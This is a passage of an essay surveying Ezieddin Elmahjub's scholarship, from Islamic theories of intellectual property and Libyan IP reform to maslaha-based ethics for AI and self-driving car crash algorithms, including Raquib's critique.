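# Ezieddin Elmahjub: a legal scholar's path from intellectual property to the Islamic ethics of AI

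## Legal training in Australia and early work on Libyan law

Ezieddin Elmahjub is an associate professor of law at Qatar University who writes on Islamic legal theory, intellectual property and artificial intelligence. Readers interested in AI ethics come across his work because he argues that the standards for judging AI should draw on several moral traditions, not only Western ones. Harvard Law School's *Ezieddin Elmahjub* (2025), a short biography, puts AI governance and data ethics first among his research interests, and the Islamic Law Blog describes him in nearly the same words.

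Before turning to AI, Elmahjub spent much of the 2010s working on patents and copyright. He asked what Islamic law could contribute to rules that European governments and the United States had largely written for the rest of the world.

### Patents, copyright and the vocabulary of Islamic law

Intellectual property (IP) consists of legal rights over inventions, texts, brands and other intangible creations. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed term. Copyright gives the author of a book, song or computer program control over copying and adaptation. The usual defence of both is that the public pays more for a while and in return gets medicines and books that nobody would otherwise have financed. In *An Islamic Vision of Intellectual Property* (2018), Elmahjub illustrates the drawback with a song. The songwriter sells the copyright to Universal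 Music Group, people start singing the song in public, and it becomes part of their culture. Anyone who wants to use part of it in a documentary still needs the company's permission and may have to pay.

Two treaties did most to make these rights global. The Berne Convention of 1886, which covers copyright, allowed France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom to join on behalf of their colonies. As a result, much of Africa and Asia acquired copyright law without asking for it. The second treaty is TRIPS, the 1994 World Trade Organization agreement that sets minimum IP standards for member states. Elmahjub relies on the legal scholars Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite for the history of the TRIPS negotiations. By their account, rich countries arrived with draft provisions, while developing countries had little expertise on how those provisions would affect the supply of medicine and educational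 material. The United States also applied pressure. In 1989, during the talks, it put Brazil and India on its Priority Watch List of the countries it thought most deserving of trade sanctions.

According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Advice on Flexibilities under the TRIPS Agreement*, the agreement's minimum standards narrowed each country's earlier freedom to fit its law to its level of development, but the agreement also contains "flexibilities" for developing and least-developed countries. In his early articles, Elmahjub tries to work out how a poor country should use the freedom that remains.

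The Islamic side of his work relies on the distinction between sharia, the divine guidance Muslims seek to follow, and fiqh, the jurists' human understanding of that guidance, expressed as rulings. A jurist can therefore revise a point of fiqh without claiming to revise sharia. Usul al-fiqh, or Islamic legal theory, is the set of methods jurists use to derive rulings from the Quran, the recorded traditions of the Prophet Muhammad and other sources.

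Classical Islamic civilisation had no counterpart to patents or copyright, so jurists ruling on them have to reason from more general principles. One is maslaha, the benefit that a ruling should serve. Another is the maqasid al-sharia, the higher objectives of Islamic law, which jurists usually list as the protection of faith, life, intellect, lineage and property. In intellectual property, the protection of life is a reason to oppose patent laws that prevent people from getting essential drugs, and the protection of intellect supports open access to teaching material. The protection of property is harder to apply, since both the inventor and the public can appeal to it.

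Few Muslim jurists would dispute any of this in the abstract. Elmahjub quotes the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, who held that sharia is "founded on wisdom and social good of the people". Jurists disagree about what the social good is, and who gets to weigh it when one person's gain is another's loss.

### From Tripoli to Brisbane, Melbourne and Singapore

Elmahjub earned his first law degrees, an LL.B. and a Masters of Civil Law, at Tripoli University in Libya, according to the speaker's biography for his 2018 Singapore seminar, *Islamic Normativity in the Public Sphere*. The biography states that he ranked top of his class throughout but gives no dates for either degree. Neither it nor the two more recent biographies state his nationality.

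He then moved to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane for a second master's degree and a doctorate, both on the interaction between Islamic legal philosophy and global IP regimes. The year of the master's degree is unknown. He completed the doctorate in 2014 under Nic Suzor, Brian Fitzgerald and Anne Fitzgerald, whom he thanks in the preface to his book. The thesis title begins with *Protection of Intellectual Property in Islamic Shari'a* and also mentions the development of Libya's IP system.

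Earlier scholars had mostly asked whether Islamic law permits IP at all. *Foundations and conditions of copyright in Islamic law*, another doctoral thesis, argued that it does, and treated copyright as a natural extension of ijtihad, the jurist's effort to reason from the sources to a new case. Elmahjub went on to examine the limits of the right in his thesis. He argued that the doctrine of abuse of rights, which forbids owners to exercise a right in a way that harms the public, gives the state a ground to intervene when the holder of a patent or copyright uses it to suppress competition. He also found support in Islamic ideas of social justice for ways of producing knowledge that depend on sharing, such as open-source projects. Both arguments favour users over owners, as does everything he later wrote on IP.

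At the Australian Intellectual Property Conference in Brisbane in February 2014, Drahos, whose history of TRIPS Elmahjub would cite, encouraged him to turn his thesis research into a book. Two of the book's chapters include portions of the thesis.

Elmahjub held teaching and research positions at QUT and at the University of New England, in New South Wales, before he moved to Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne. No biography gives the order of the first two posts or the length of either. At New England, Mark Perry commented on the ideas in the thesis and helped him shape them into a book proposal. At Swinburne he was a lecturer by 2017 and still one in April 2018. He taught copyright, real property, contemporary legal issues and research methodologies there, and wrote most of the book, with encouragement from the law school's founding dean, Dan Hunter.

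He also held a research fellowship at the National University of Singapore (NUS), run jointly by the Centre for Asian Legal Studies and the Asian Law Institute. The dates of the fellowship are not public, but the book lists him as a visiting fellow of both bodies while he was still employed at Swinburne. He credits his time at NUS with most of his ideas on the social good and the public interest in Islamic thought.

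In a seminar on 5 April 2018, Elmahjub asked whether Muslims in a mixed society can argue for their values in terms that their non-Muslim neighbours could accept. He took this framing from the American philosopher John Rawls, who hoped that people with different doctrines might reach an "overlapping consensus" on shared rules. Elmahjub also asked whether the maqasid should be read as consequentialist, so that the best ruling is the one with the best total results, or as deontological, so that some duties hold whatever the results. Classical jurists had not asked this question in this form. He ranked life, fairness and dignity first, as duties, and the promotion of wealth second.

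In the seminar abstract, Elmahjub names life, fairness, wealth and dignity as the objectives. Only life and wealth are among the usual five. He adds fairness and dignity and leaves out faith, intellect and lineage, though he later includes knowledge among the goals of a good society. A more traditional jurist could fairly complain that he picked the objectives easiest to share with liberal philosophers and then found that Islam and liberal philosophy agree. He would presumably reply that the Quran and the Prophet's traditions support the substitution, but the overlap with Rawls is not evidence that they do.

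### The 2016 article on Libya

Before the book, Elmahjub published a more practical work, *Intellectual Property and Development in the Arab World* (2016), a 33-page article in the *Arab Law Quarterly*. It examined a plan to revise Libya's IP laws by raising the standards of protection and strengthening enforcement for rights holders. The policymakers behind the plan assumed that higher standards would help the country develop. Elmahjub evaluated that assumption for Libya in particular and rejected it.

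Libya's intellectual property laws plainly needed some revision. The patent statute in WIPO's collection of national laws is Law No. 8 of 1959, and the trade mark statute dates from 1956. According to *Libya Intellectual Property Law*, a guide by the African law firm Adams & Adams, the government enacted a new commercial law in 2010 with provisions on trade marks, including protection for well-known marks. But it never issued the regulations to implement that law, so the authorities kept applying the 1956 statute. More recent changes are also modest. In March 2026 Adams & Adams reported reforms to the Trade Mark Office's procedures.

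Elmahjub also wanted to reform these old statutes, but he disagreed with the direction of the reform. He held that a country at Libya's level of development has to resist the unnecessary privatisation of knowledge through IP law, because its people need access to knowledge before they can build on it. In his book, he argues that strong IP rights mostly benefit large producers in rich countries, and that innovation is cumulative, with each inventor or author reworking what others have left. If that is right, a new exclusive right in a country that imports most of its technology and textbooks sends money abroad and makes it more expensive for local inventors to get the knowledge they build on.

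He therefore recommended that Libya adopt policy measures and amend its legislation to expand what he called the "open zone", the stock of knowledge and cultural resources that people may access and reuse. He wrote of "unnecessary" privatisation, which implies that some privatisation is justified. Libyan officials would need more than a general preference for openness to decide whether it is justified for, say, a drug patent or a translated engineering manual.

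The article's subtitle, *A Development Agenda for Libyan Intellectual Property System*, echoes an international campaign. Brazil and Argentina asked WIPO in October 2004 to reconsider its work for developing countries, and three years later the member states established a WIPO Development Agenda, as Olwan recounts in *A Pragmatic Approach to Intellectual Property and Development*, a study of Jordanian copyright law. Elmahjub applied that programme to Libya's legal system. In a companion article of the same year, *A Case for Flexible Intellectual Property Protection in Developing Countries*, he argued more generally that research from history, psychology and economics gives developing countries reason to be sceptical when richer countries offer them their own models of strong protection.

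The policymakers also had a serious case. A drug company that expects local firms to copy its product has little reason to launch it in that market, and less to build a laboratory there. Ali Imam argued in 2006, in a passage quoted in *Balancing the Inventors Interest Against the Public Interest*, that stronger patents in developing countries are necessary for "a rapid flow of new pharmaceutical products" and would encourage investment in research and development. Foreign investors may also take TRIPS-level protection as a sign that a country's courts and ministries are reliable, in which case the law is worth having even if nobody in the country ever files an important patent.

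It is doubtful how much of this applied to Libya in 2016, when rival governments were fighting over the country and investors deciding whether to build there had more pressing concerns than patent law. The pharmaceutical argument also has little bearing on copyright in schoolbooks. But it does expose a gap in Elmahjub's position. Showing that policymakers have only assumed a benefit does not prove that there is none, and wider access to existing medicines does not help with a medicine that the manufacturer never brings to the market.

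### A rule for when the evidence runs out

Elmahjub took up this problem of missing evidence in *Fair Use and Fairness in Copyright* (2017), an article about Australia that he wrote with his former supervisor, Suzor. They observe that nobody knows how much copyright protection would maximise welfare, and cite a survey of the economic literature that found nothing in it to guide lawmakers towards an optimal standard. In practice, they argue, lawmakers have assumed that if some protection is good, more must be better. They propose that where calculating total welfare gives no answer, the law should by default lean towards equality and therefore favour users.

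The default is based on Rawls's theory that basic liberties must be equal for all, and that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they bring compensating benefits to everyone, particularly the least advantaged. Elmahjub and Suzor do not count copyright in its full modern form among the basic liberties, so it must meet the second condition. It meets that condition poorly, because large rights holders collect a disproportionate share of the wealth and only a tiny proportion of authors succeed commercially.

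This time the reforms are specific. The two authors want the law to treat permitted uses of a work as positive rights of the user, as the Supreme Court of Canada has done, and no longer as narrow exceptions to the owner's rights. Three changes to Australian law follow:

- A commercial service that helps people make a permitted use could rely on its customers' purposes in its own defence, which Australian courts had refused to allow.
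- Contracts could no longer so easily take away uses that copyright law permits.
- Australia would adopt a general right of fair use, as the Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended, over the protests of rights holders.

The first of these fits a little awkwardly with an argument from equality, since the services that would gain from it include large companies. But the default rule is an advance on the Libyan article because it turns a general suspicion of strong rights into a statement about who bears the burden of proof. Under it, the officials in Tripoli would have had to produce evidence for their assumption before they raised protection.

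## An Islamic theory of intellectual property

Elmahjub and Suzor had taken their preference for users from Rawls. In *An Islamic Vision of Intellectual Property*, Elmahjub set out to reach a similar position from the Quran, the traditions of the Prophet and the writings of Muslim jurists. The copyright page gives 2018 as the year of first publication, but Cambridge University Press dates the online edition to February 2019 and the print edition to 2019.

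Elmahjub concludes that IP is "one legal right within a complicated distributive scheme" that affects fundamental human rights, equal opportunities and human capabilities. He still accepts rewarding effort and maximising economic efficiency as reasons for granting patents and copyright, but they apply only after everyone's basic needs are secure, and even then they must be weighed against fairness.

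### How the argument runs

Elmahjub begins by tracing IP law from the Venetian patent statute of 1474 and England's Statute of Anne of 1710 to the Berne Convention and TRIPS, and treats it as a product of Western societies. European governments mostly defended it as the natural right of creators, while the United States defended it as a bargain that leaves the public better off. He finds neither defence satisfactory. The first does not explain why the reward for creative work has to be a property right. The second allows a gain for the majority to outweigh the losses of people who cannot get medicine or schoolbooks, which he sees no reason to accept.

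IP law now governs people of every moral tradition, about a fifth of them Muslims, and Elmahjub uses its Western history to argue that no single tradition should set its terms. This is a narrower point than rejecting a rule because it is Western, which would not be a sound argument.

He then has to show that Islamic doctrine permits IP. In chapter 2 he reviews the sources of Islamic law and argues that the maqasid are chiefly needs that a society must meet, rather than a total amount of income or happiness that it should increase. He compares this view to that of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its members are able to do and be. In chapter 3 he joins the majority of Muslim scholars in accepting IP, which a minority reject. His reasoning starts from physical property. Classical jurists held that someone who brought vacant land into use could acquire it, and Elmahjub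 compares this with John Locke's theory that labour creates ownership. He adds arguments from efficiency and from the bond between a work and its maker's personality, so that the case for IP does not depend on a single theory.

The comparison with land is limited because many people can use the same formula without interfering with each other, while two families cannot each plant the same field as they please. Clearing land may earn someone a right to exclude others from it, but a further argument is needed to show that devising a formula earns a similar right.

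In chapter 4, Elmahjub uses the maqasid of life, intellect and wealth to assess how IP law works in practice. He finds that the system puts economic growth first, whereas under the maqasid it would come second.

Chapter 5 sets out three principles of justice. Society must first meet essential needs. It must then give everyone fair access to opportunities, which Elmahjub treats as an entitlement from God. It must also keep correcting inequalities in the distribution of resources for the sake of people at the margins. Islamic precedents for this last principle include zakat (obligatory alms) and the rules of inheritance, which both redistribute wealth even when it was properly acquired. An IP right is therefore never final, and the state must adjust it if it gives its holder control over a large market.

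Chapter 6 sets out the starting point for knowledge itself, called the Pact of Istikhlaf. Istikhlaf means trusteeship, the idea that God created the earth's resources and entrusted them to humankind. Elmahjub extends this to intangible things. God's ownership amounts in practice to common ownership, which neither the state nor a religious authority may take over. Anyone who wants an exclusive right must justify it by labour, personal need or efficiency. This shifts the burden of proof in much the same way as the default rule for Australia, but on the basis of theology rather than Rawls. Elmahjub expects it to be useful in disputed cases such as business methods, methods of medical treatment and databases. He also rejects, as a general assumption, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's fear that people will exhaust whatever they hold in common.

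In chapter 7, Elmahjub proposes that the law treat permitted uses as rights of the user, as he and Suzor had urged. He also discusses the length of protection, the return of formalities as a condition of copyright, and state-sponsored rewards that would bring more work into the public domain. Many of these ideas come from secular critics of IP such as Lawrence Lessig and James Boyle. He regards this agreement as a strength because people with different doctrines can then support the same reforms.

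The agreement is less independent than it looks, though, as with the objectives Elmahjub chose for his Singapore seminar. He writes in his preface that Rawls, Sen, Nussbaum and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, led him to read the Islamic sources very differently from mainstream jurists.

### A patented drug under two tests

Early in the book, Elmahjub imagines a corporation that has invested hundreds of millions of dollars, and relied on publicly funded research, to create an essential drug for a terrible illness. He asks how far the corporation may use its patent to set the price, stop others from reverse-engineering the drug, and keep generic versions from people in poor countries.

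The usual incentive argument is that without a patent, rivals who paid for none of the research could undercut the company that developed the drug, so the company might never have started. Some patients cannot afford the higher price a patent allows and go without the drug. Defenders of patents regret this but weigh it against the lives that this drug and later ones will save.

Under the Islamic test, patients come first because health is among the basic needs that society must meet for everyone, regardless of their ability to pay or the effect on efficiency. The company must then show why it needs an exclusive right and how strong a right its own labour justifies. Public funding would weaken its claim, since taxpayers have already borne part of the cost. The patent must also leave other researchers able to study the drug and build on it. Elmahjub does not set a price or a patent length,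 but he clearly doubts that the company may block generic supplies to people who would otherwise go without the drug.

For the poorest countries, the two tests may give the same answer, and an economist could accept it without relying on theology. Patients there contribute very little to a drug company's revenue, so generic supplies barely weaken the incentive to develop drugs as long as the cheap pills are not resold in rich markets.

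A disease like malaria is a harder case. When nearly all the patients are poor, a patent earns too little to pay for the research, and a duty to supply the drug cheaply gives the company even less reason to look for one. Someone else, most obviously governments, then has to pay, so the state rewards of chapter 7 become a necessary part of the theory. According to Khan and Ahmad, in *Sharīʼah Analysis of Theoretical Justification for Pharmaceutical Patent Protection*, more than two billion people lack access to life-saving medicines.

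A court would also have trouble making a reward proportional to labour. Drug companies spend much of their research budget on compounds that fail, and the size of a fair reward depends heavily on whether the work on those compounds counts.

### Cinar's review and Ebrahim's case for patents

Peter Drahos and Dan Hunter both praised the book in endorsements for its publisher, but they had also encouraged Elmahjub to write it. Ali Ekber Cinar of McGill University reviewed it in the *Asian Journal of Comparative Law* in January 2024 and found it clear, carefully argued and well informed about modern IP theory. Cinar also thought it original in a field where many works repeat one another.

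The main objection is that Elmahjub relies on old concepts such as maqasid, maslaha and istikhlaf but often cites only modern authors for them. He also quotes verses of the Quran without reporting how commentators have read them over fourteen centuries. Cinar allows that the novelty of the subject might excuse this, but Elmahjub does not offer this or any other justification. The gap is serious because the book's claim to be an Islamic theory depends on the tradition. A reader can accept every step of the argument from common ownership to generic drugs and still wonder whether classical jurists understood istikhlaf as anything like a public domain.

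Cinar also asked whether the theory has practical consequences or is "solely an intellectual exercise". Elmahjub says little about who holds authority to make Islamic law today. He often discusses patents, copyright and trade marks together, and he contrasts Western ideas with Eastern ones without defining either. He also doesn't ask whether the madhhabs, the schools of Islamic law, still matter for IP. They may matter a good deal, because on one Hanafi view property must have a physical form that somebody can possess, which would rule out patents altogether.

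In *Intellectual Property Through a Non-Western Lens*, Ebrahim (2021) mentions the Hanafi view but argues that patents are permissible in an Islamic legal system. Ebrahim draws on usufruct, the right to use and profit from something without owning it, and on the state's role as trustee. Ebrahim also gives commercial justifications, such as the assurance that patents give people doing business. In *Shari'a and the Protection of Intellectual Property*, Raslan likewise holds that sharia principles can support IP even though sharia did not regulate it.

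Religious authority also supports this position. In 1988 the Islamic Fiqh Academy, an international body of jurists, resolved that sharia protects copyright and patents and that their holders may freely dispose of them. Ebrahim points out that the academy did not share its reasoning.

Ebrahim cites Elmahjub's remark about the Western origins of IP in support of an "extreme" view, that IP is a Western product and contrary to Islamic teachings. Elmahjub does think IP is a Western product, but he accepts patents. The two disagree over where to begin. Ebrahim first establishes that patents are legitimate, then considers the public interest when lawmakers decide what inventors may patent and when courts choose remedies. Elmahjub begins with common access and wants a reason for each exclusive right. In the drug case, then, Ebrahim's approach would give the company a valid right at the outset, and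 the public would have to justify restricting it. The academy's resolution favours Ebrahim here, but it gives no reasons, so it will not persuade anyone who has asked for them.

### Duty and benefit in Islamic legal theory

Whether a jurist accepts Elmahjub's order of priorities depends on whether they think total benefit may override duties, a question he had raised in Singapore. *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse* (Elmahjub, 2021), published in the *Oxford Journal of Law and Religion* that February, examined the utility-based and duty-based readings of maslaha. Several modern scholars had described maslaha as utilitarian, and Elmahjub tested this description against the classical jurists. In doing so, he provided some of the analysis that Cinar would find missing from the book.

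The most difficult source for Elmahjub's argument is al-Ghazali, the jurist and theologian (d. 1111) who listed the five maqasid. Al-Ghazali imagined an invading army that uses Muslim captives as a human shield. If the defenders hold back, the invaders will conquer the land and kill everyone, including the captives. If the defenders strike, they will kill innocent people themselves. He allowed them to strike, which seems to imply that many lives outweigh a few. Yet he would not let the passengers of a sinking boat throw one person overboard to save the rest, and he rejected torturing a suspected thief to get information.

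Elmahjub explains the difference by noting that al-Ghazali allowed such reasoning only when the benefit is universal. The invaders threaten the entire community, whereas the boat holds only some of its members. In the first case, the duty to preserve society conflicts with the duty to spare the innocent, and on this reading al-Ghazali ranks duties rather than adding up benefits.

This works well for the boat and the thief but is less convincing for the captives, because the defenders rank the duties based on what will happen otherwise. Elmahjub concedes that the example's consequentialist character is hard to deny. A simpler reading would be that al-Ghazali held a duty-based view with an exception for catastrophe.

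Other jurists weighed benefits openly. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, who died in 1210, defined benefit as pleasure and harm as pain, and judged acts by the balance. In the fourteenth century, al-Shatibi held that only revelation can identify the good, but that jurists should then maximise it. He thought it right to sacrifice one life to save many. Rashid Rida, who published around 1,061 fatwas (non-binding legal opinions) between 1903 and 1935, permitted Russian Muslims to fight for Russia against Japan. He reasoned that service might bring their community the privileges of other citizens, and that refusal might bring oppression. He did not ask whether the war was just. The Tunisian jurist Ibn Ashur, by contrast, held that euthanasia is wrong regardless of the consequences.

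Elmahjub responds to this record by proposing a hybrid in which duties protect basic human needs categorically, and jurists may calculate consequences in certain other situations. As in the book, needs come first and efficiency second. But the hybrid gives consequentialists a place in the system, although he had denied in the book that the Islamic idea of the social good was rooted in consequentialism.

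Elmahjub still needs the duty-based reading for his IP theory, because a jurist who followed al-Shatibi could defend the drug company's high price if it financed cures for more people than it excluded. Yet even the duty-based jurists give him less support than he needs. Al-Ghazali's examples of the boat and the thief concern things that nobody may do to another person, while the basic needs in the book are things that society must supply. Everyone can refrain from throwing passengers overboard, but a health ministry with a fixed budget cannot treat every patient. It has to weigh some needs against others, and a categorical duty provides no method for doing so. Elmahjub acknowledges that he has yet to work out which problems call for duty and which for calculation, and he kept both readings when he turned to AI in 2023.

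### Common ground in plural societies

Meanwhile, Elmahjub (2019) developed the argument of his Singapore seminar in *Transformative Vision of Islamic Jurisprudence and the Pursuit of Common Ground*, which the *Asian Journal of Comparative Law* put online that November. He argued that plural societies have no good reason to exclude religious ideas of the social good from public justification, since religion can move people to cooperate. He also argued that Islamic ethics is adaptable, and that critics are wrong to see it as a rigid code that leaves little to human reason. In his view, Islamic doctrine has always defined the social good by essential human needs, which is why it overlaps with the work of Sen and Nussbaum.

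The first proposition puts him at odds with Rawls, who wanted citizens to argue about justice from premises that others could share. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more lenient. He thought believers could keep their religious reasons but had to express them in language accessible to everyone else. In the 2021 article Elmahjub tries to meet both requirements. He suggests that a Muslim who opposes physician-assisted suicide should not rest the case on God's prohibition, but on an argument that a secular citizen can at least assess, namely that every life has intrinsic value and killing therefore violates a duty.

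The translation, however, omits the religious basis of al-Ghazali's ethics. He belonged to the Ash'arite school of theology, which holds that an act is wrong because revelation forbids it. Elmahjub calls this position "textual deontology". It has the form of a duty-based ethics, but its duties get their authority from scripture, which a secular deontologist does not accept as a source of authority. The two can agree on one rule and disagree on another, when scripture and secular reasoning lead to different conclusions.

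The different starting points are compatible with Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, which requires only that adherents of each doctrine support the shared principles for their own reasons. Such a consensus seems achievable on access to essential medicines. Secular citizens disagree among themselves about assisted suicide, however, and a Muslim who argues in secular terms joins one side of that dispute.

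## The first papers on AI ethics, 2023

Elmahjub published two papers on AI ethics in the second half of 2023. Both rely on the utility-based and duty-based readings of maslaha that he had found in the classical jurists. The two readings can lead to the same conclusion about a patented drug, at least in the poorest countries, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what a self-driving car should do when it is about to hit someone.

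### One pedestrian or five

Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, considered what a self-driving car should do when it can no longer avoid a crash and can only affect whom it hurts. Philosophers call such cases trolley problems, after a runaway tram that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The people who write a self-driving car's software have to make this choice in advance. Junaid Qadir is a computer engineer at Qatar University, where Elmahjub was by then an associate professor of law.

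The two authors object that the West's economic and political influence has led its ethical traditions to shape most of the debate on crash software, although the cars will drive in countries with other traditions. They use maslaha as the test of what the car should do. They find two views among the classical jurists about preserving life, one close to duty-based ethics and the other to consequentialism.

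Elmahjub had described both views eight months earlier in *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care* (Elmahjub, 2022). The jurists he discusses all want to preserve life but disagree about whether anyone may sacrifice one life for the sake of others.

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and it can swerve onto a pavement where one person is standing. Al-Ghazali's rule for the sinking boat forbids the swerve, so the five die. His exception for the human shield applies only when the entire community is in danger, so the car could not swerve even to save fifty pedestrians.

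On al-Shatibi's view, the car should swerve. Elmahjub compares the case to the trolley problem and notes that al-Ghazali's ban leads to "the exact opposite outcome". Al-Razi would presumably side with al-Shatibi, since he held that an act becomes obligatory when it brings more good than harm. Al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam, a jurist who died in 1261, distinguished more finely between obligatory, permissible and prohibited acts, depending on how much good and harm they involve. If the good and harm are equal, the act is merely permissible. A car that had to hit one of two pedestrians could therefore hit either, and would have to swerve only if that clearly did less harm.

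The boat is an imperfect model for the car, because the passengers know who is on board, whereas a programmer writes the car's rule years before anyone steps onto the road. Any pedestrian is more likely to be among the five than to be the one person on the pavement. A rule that tells the car to swerve therefore lowers everyone's risk of death, which gives each of them a reason to accept it in advance. A follower of al-Ghazali could reply that the car still kills a particular person, who, unlike the passenger on the boat, was in no danger until the car turned. On this view, the case for forbidding the act is stronger for the car than for the boat.

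Elmahjub and Qadir also compare the Islamic approaches with the Western ones and find both similarities and differences. The overlap is large, and if al-Ghazali and al-Shatibi give a carmaker the same two answers as Kant and Bentham, it is not obvious what the carmaker gains by consulting them. Doing so might not change the software at all, but it would change the justification. A regulator in a Muslim country could defend a rule to the public more easily by citing al-Shatibi than by citing Bentham, but would have to answer citizens who prefer al-Ghazali.

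### The turn to AI

In print, Elmahjub explains his work on AI by pointing to the state of the debate. With Qadir, he points out that self-driving cars will operate among people of many cultures and religions. In the second paper, he describes 2023 as a critical time for setting ethical norms for AI. The public record does not show who proposed the collaboration or what first drew him to the subject.

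Qatar University partly funded the crash paper through a High Impact Internal Grant. The university's library files the article under both law and computer science. Elmahjub wrote the second paper alone and had no specific grant for it, but the Qatar National Library paid to make it free to read.

### A moral standard from several traditions

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (Elmahjub, 2023), published in *Philosophy and Technology* that November, extends the argument from cars to AI in general. It calls for pluralist ethical benchmarking, which means judging AI by standards drawn from several moral traditions. "Benchmark" here means a moral standard, whereas engineers normally use the word for a scored test of a model. Elmahjub later co-wrote a test of that kind, *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which measures what models know about Islamic law.

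He describes the existing debate as predominantly "Western or Eurocentric", much as he had described IP law in his book. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 documents on AI ethics from around the world. More than half mentioned transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, which could suggest that the existing standards are already fairly universal. But the documents differed considerably in what they meant by these words and how much weight they gave to each, and a moral tradition can make a real difference to both.

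Elmahjub lists autonomy among the challenges that AI raises. Secular medical ethics gives a conscious patient the right to refuse treatment, and some Western courts have held that this right outweighs the sanctity of life. Elmahjub argued in 2022 that autonomy has very little force in Islamic medical ethics, because God owns human life and people hold it in trust. An AI adviser that always put the patient's choice first would therefore favor the secular view, even if its designers considered it neutral.

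*JaleesBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants make good spiritual company, reports a newer study in which Wingate and colleagues gave 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions about matters such as grief and honesty. The models brought up religion less often than the people surveyed expected, especially in practical, personal situations. This supports part of Elmahjub's complaint, though "Western" may be the wrong word for the problem. The study came from a group that includes Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all American universities with religious roots.

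### From scripture to a new technology

Elmahjub uses textual and non-textual sources to construct an Islamic standard for AI. The textual sources are the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet, which do not address machine learning. Jurists have long expressed this problem in the maxim that texts are limited while social change is not.

Analogy is the most cautious way to go beyond the texts. The Quran prohibits wine because it intoxicates, so jurists extend the ban to marijuana. This works only when a text covers something similar, and for much of AI no text does. Al-Juwayni, al-Ghazali's teacher, thought jurists should stop there. Al-Ghazali allowed them to rely on the objectives of the law where no text gives an answer. Elmahjub's project depends on al-Ghazali being right, because an Islamic ethics of AI limited to close analogies would offer little guidance on self-driving cars.

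Elmahjub defines maslaha as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with divine will, a definition broad enough to allow both a utility-based and a duty-based reading. According to him, a jurist who follows the utility-based reading can support giving priority to the technical infrastructure for AI because it will increase welfare, while one who follows the duty-based reading can refuse to treat utility as the only measure.

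The two readings treat road tests of unfinished self-driving cars differently. On the utility-based reading, a government should allow the tests if earlier use of the cars would save more lives than the tests would take. On the duty-based reading, pedestrians near a test car are subjects in a dangerous experiment, and the number of people who benefit later does not determine whether the tests are permissible. In 2021, Elmahjub had used the example of medical research to object that a purely utilitarian jurist would have to accept dangerous research on human subjects whenever society gained more than the subjects lost.

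Neither reading gives a complete answer. Any new vehicle puts someone at risk, and a duty that forbade all risk would keep even ambulances off the road. A jurist who prefers the duty-based reading still has to decide how much risk is too much, which seems hard to do without estimating consequences.

### When the readings conflict

Elmahjub says in his summary of the paper that the two readings coexist, but he gives no rule for choosing between them. He had offered a rule for end-of-life care, though it is unclear whether it would work for AI.

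Elmahjub puts duty before consequences. Doctors must begin by respecting the patient's life, which excludes euthanasia and requires safeguards against a hasty decision to stop treatment. He suggests that every member of the medical team should agree that the patient is dying, that some time should pass before they act, and that they should consult the patient or the family. They may consider pain, the chance of recovery and the cost only after these steps. The safeguards matter because doctors make mistakes, and he cites a study in which up to 23 per cent of judgements that treatment was futile were wrong.

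Elmahjub added Amartya Sen's idea of "evaluator relativity", which holds that the right choice can depend on who is making it. For example, we cannot blame a father for saving his own son, even if more people die as a result. He combined this with an Islamic maxim that God rewards a qualified person who sincerely tries to reach the right judgement, whatever they decide. Two careful doctors could therefore reach different decisions about similar patients without either being at fault.

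The first part of the rule applies fairly well to AI. A hospital could require safeguards before using a model to advise on treatment, and weigh harms and benefits afterwards. In the crash case, though, ranking duty first means following al-Ghazali, and a follower of al-Shatibi has no reason to accept that.

Evaluator relativity is even harder to apply. A doctor decides about one patient at a time and can change course, while a programmer decides for every car that runs the software. It is also unclear who the evaluator would be. If it is the owner, the car might protect the owner's children at the expense of five strangers, as the father in Sen's example may do. But if the manufacturer sold this setting to everyone, each car would endanger the other owners' children. The maxim about sincere judgement is no more useful here, because it is a rule for assigning blame afterwards and the programmer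 needs to know what to write.

Pluralist benchmarking has a similar gap. Adding Islamic ethics to the standards for AI makes them more representative, but it doesn't help decide whether a car should swerve, because there is disagreement on that within the Islamic tradition too. Elmahjub's earlier work on plural societies suggests looking for rules that people can support for different reasons. That might work for a ban on hiring software that discriminates by race, but it would not produce a crash rule, since the two sides want the car to do opposite things.

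### Raquib's criticism and the reply

Raquib's six-page response, *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy and Technology*. Elmahjub replied in *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, which discusses four areas of disagreement: the meaning of maslaha, the interdisciplinary understanding of AI, the representation of standard Islamic values, and the use of Islamic jurisprudence to assess AI technologies.

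In 2022 Raquib and three co-authors had already proposed an Islamic ethics of AI based on virtue, meaning the character that people should develop. In their framework the maqasid determine what a society should value, and virtuous designers, officials and users put those values into practice. One of the co-authors was Qadir, who wrote with both Raquib and Elmahjub within two years. Elmahjub had set virtue ethics aside in 2021 because the jurists he studied were much more concerned with what a Muslim should do than with what sort of person to be. He acknowledged exceptions such as Ibn Miskawayh (d. 1030), who tried to bring Aristotle's account of virtue into Islamic ethics.

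This difference helps to explain all four disputes. The positions below come from what each of them had written elsewhere.

**The meaning of maslaha.** Raquib and her co-authors distrust calculations of utility because the results reflect the biases of whoever makes them, and because nobody can foresee all the effects of a powerful technology. They judge consequences by whether they preserve the five objectives, and put preventing harm to the public ahead of gaining benefits for it. Elmahjub can point out that al-Razi and al-Izz defined the good in terms of pleasure or happiness, so the utility-based reading has a history. But he accepts that neither jurist would have allowed euthanasia to reduce suffering. Both sides want consequences to count within limits set by revelation, but they disagree about how strict those limits are.

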